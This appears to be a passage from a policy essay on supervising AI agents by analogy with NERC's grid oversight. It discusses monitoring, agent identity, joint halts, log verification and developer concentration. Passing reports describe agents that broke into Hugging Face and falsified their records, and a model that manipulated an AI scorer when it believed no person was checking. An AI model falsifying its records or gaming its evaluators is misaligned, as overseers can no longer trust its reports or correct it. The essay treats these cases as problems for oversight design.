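Power plants run for decades, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. A ride-through rule came nine years after the first large solar loss, and many generations of agents would pass in that time. NERC may be too slow even for the grid. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) argues that NERC is failing to embrace the new approaches needed for intermittent renewable power.

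The design can mostly adapt to this. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the changes in each version of a model. The supervisor could mark every lesson with the versions it applies to and withdraw it once the failure no longer occurs in tests. A limit on how many retries a shared service accepts should stay useful longer than a rule about any particular model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that periodic reports may leave regulators unable to monitor agents and suggests continuous visibility instead, which is another reason to collect data directly from the shared services.

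The lack of a common physical signal like the grid's frequency is harder to overcome. Retry rates can indicate overloads, but each service has its own, so the supervisor would have to collect them all. Other harms wouldn't show up in traffic. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by about 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to communicate and nothing broke down, so only price data could reveal the problem.

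A supervisor can add measurements for one kind of harm at a time, but it will miss harms that nobody has thought to measure. It could automate much of the monitoring. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Mills Review recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, develop AI-enabled supervision. Automation would speed up the search for harms, but the supervisor would still have to decide which harms to look for.

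A power plant needs a physical line to connect to the grid, and the grid's operators can refuse to connect the plant or cut it off. But anyone with a suitable computer can run an agent from any country without telling a supervisor. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. Websites had a similar problem with security certificates until a free service called Let's Encrypt largely solved it, but no organisation has done the same for agents.

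Shared services are the closest equivalent to a physical connection. The payment service could accept requests at full speed from agents with a registered operator and very few requests from the rest, which would give foreign and unregistered operators a reason to register. This would work wherever agents need something scarce, such as payments or computing power, but not for agents that only post on open forums.

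Stopping a failure that spreads across several services is harder. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt, and that a company that triggered one might be liable for the interruption. A national law could protect the company at home, but protecting it across borders would take an international agreement, and Hammond and colleagues observe that international oversight of AI has been slow to develop.

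Agents' accounts of their own actions are less trustworthy than a relay's log. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified some of their records. The supervisor can therefore compare an agent's records with those of the services it used. If the agent's log shows one payment request and the service's log shows four, the service's log deserves more trust, because neither the agent nor its operator controls it.

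It is harder to establish why an agent acted as it did. Investigators could run the same version of the agent many times and change one condition, such as the size of the discount, but only if the developer had kept that version and let them use it. They could not recreate all the other agents exactly. They would also need AI systems to read logs of this length, and those systems can be fooled. In a test by Hammond and colleagues, a small model trained on documents about such tricks tried to manipulate an AI scorer in 4% of cases, but never when told that a person would do the scoring. People would still have to check samples of the raw logs.

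The most serious difference may be the dependence on a few competing developers. NERC oversees well over a thousand companies, many of which serve separate territories and lose little by helping one another. The ten purchasing firms might all rely on models from two or three developers that compete for the same customers. A single update can therefore fix or break many agents at once.

It also undermines several of NERC's practices. Leaving a developer's name out of a lesson does little to hide its identity if only three developers could have had the problem. Outside experts who review a report may work for a rival, so the developer will want to keep technical details from them. And a forecast of agents' behaviour depends on release plans that developers keep secret.

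The same concentration makes industry self-regulation riskier. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Another Lawfare article noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a proposal for such an AI regulator in 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the history of securities regulation shows why the division of work between private experts and government may not stay so clear. Because there are only a handful of large AI developers, each would also have far more influence over such a body than a typical power company has over NERC.

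A supervisor could reduce that influence by employing its own analysts and giving most of its board seats to people who do not work for developers, including some who operate shared services. But it could not make developers cooperate. NERC can leave event analysis voluntary partly because power companies need one another's help to keep the grid running. AI developers have less reason to help their rivals, so a supervisor of agents would need a legal right to their records from the start.
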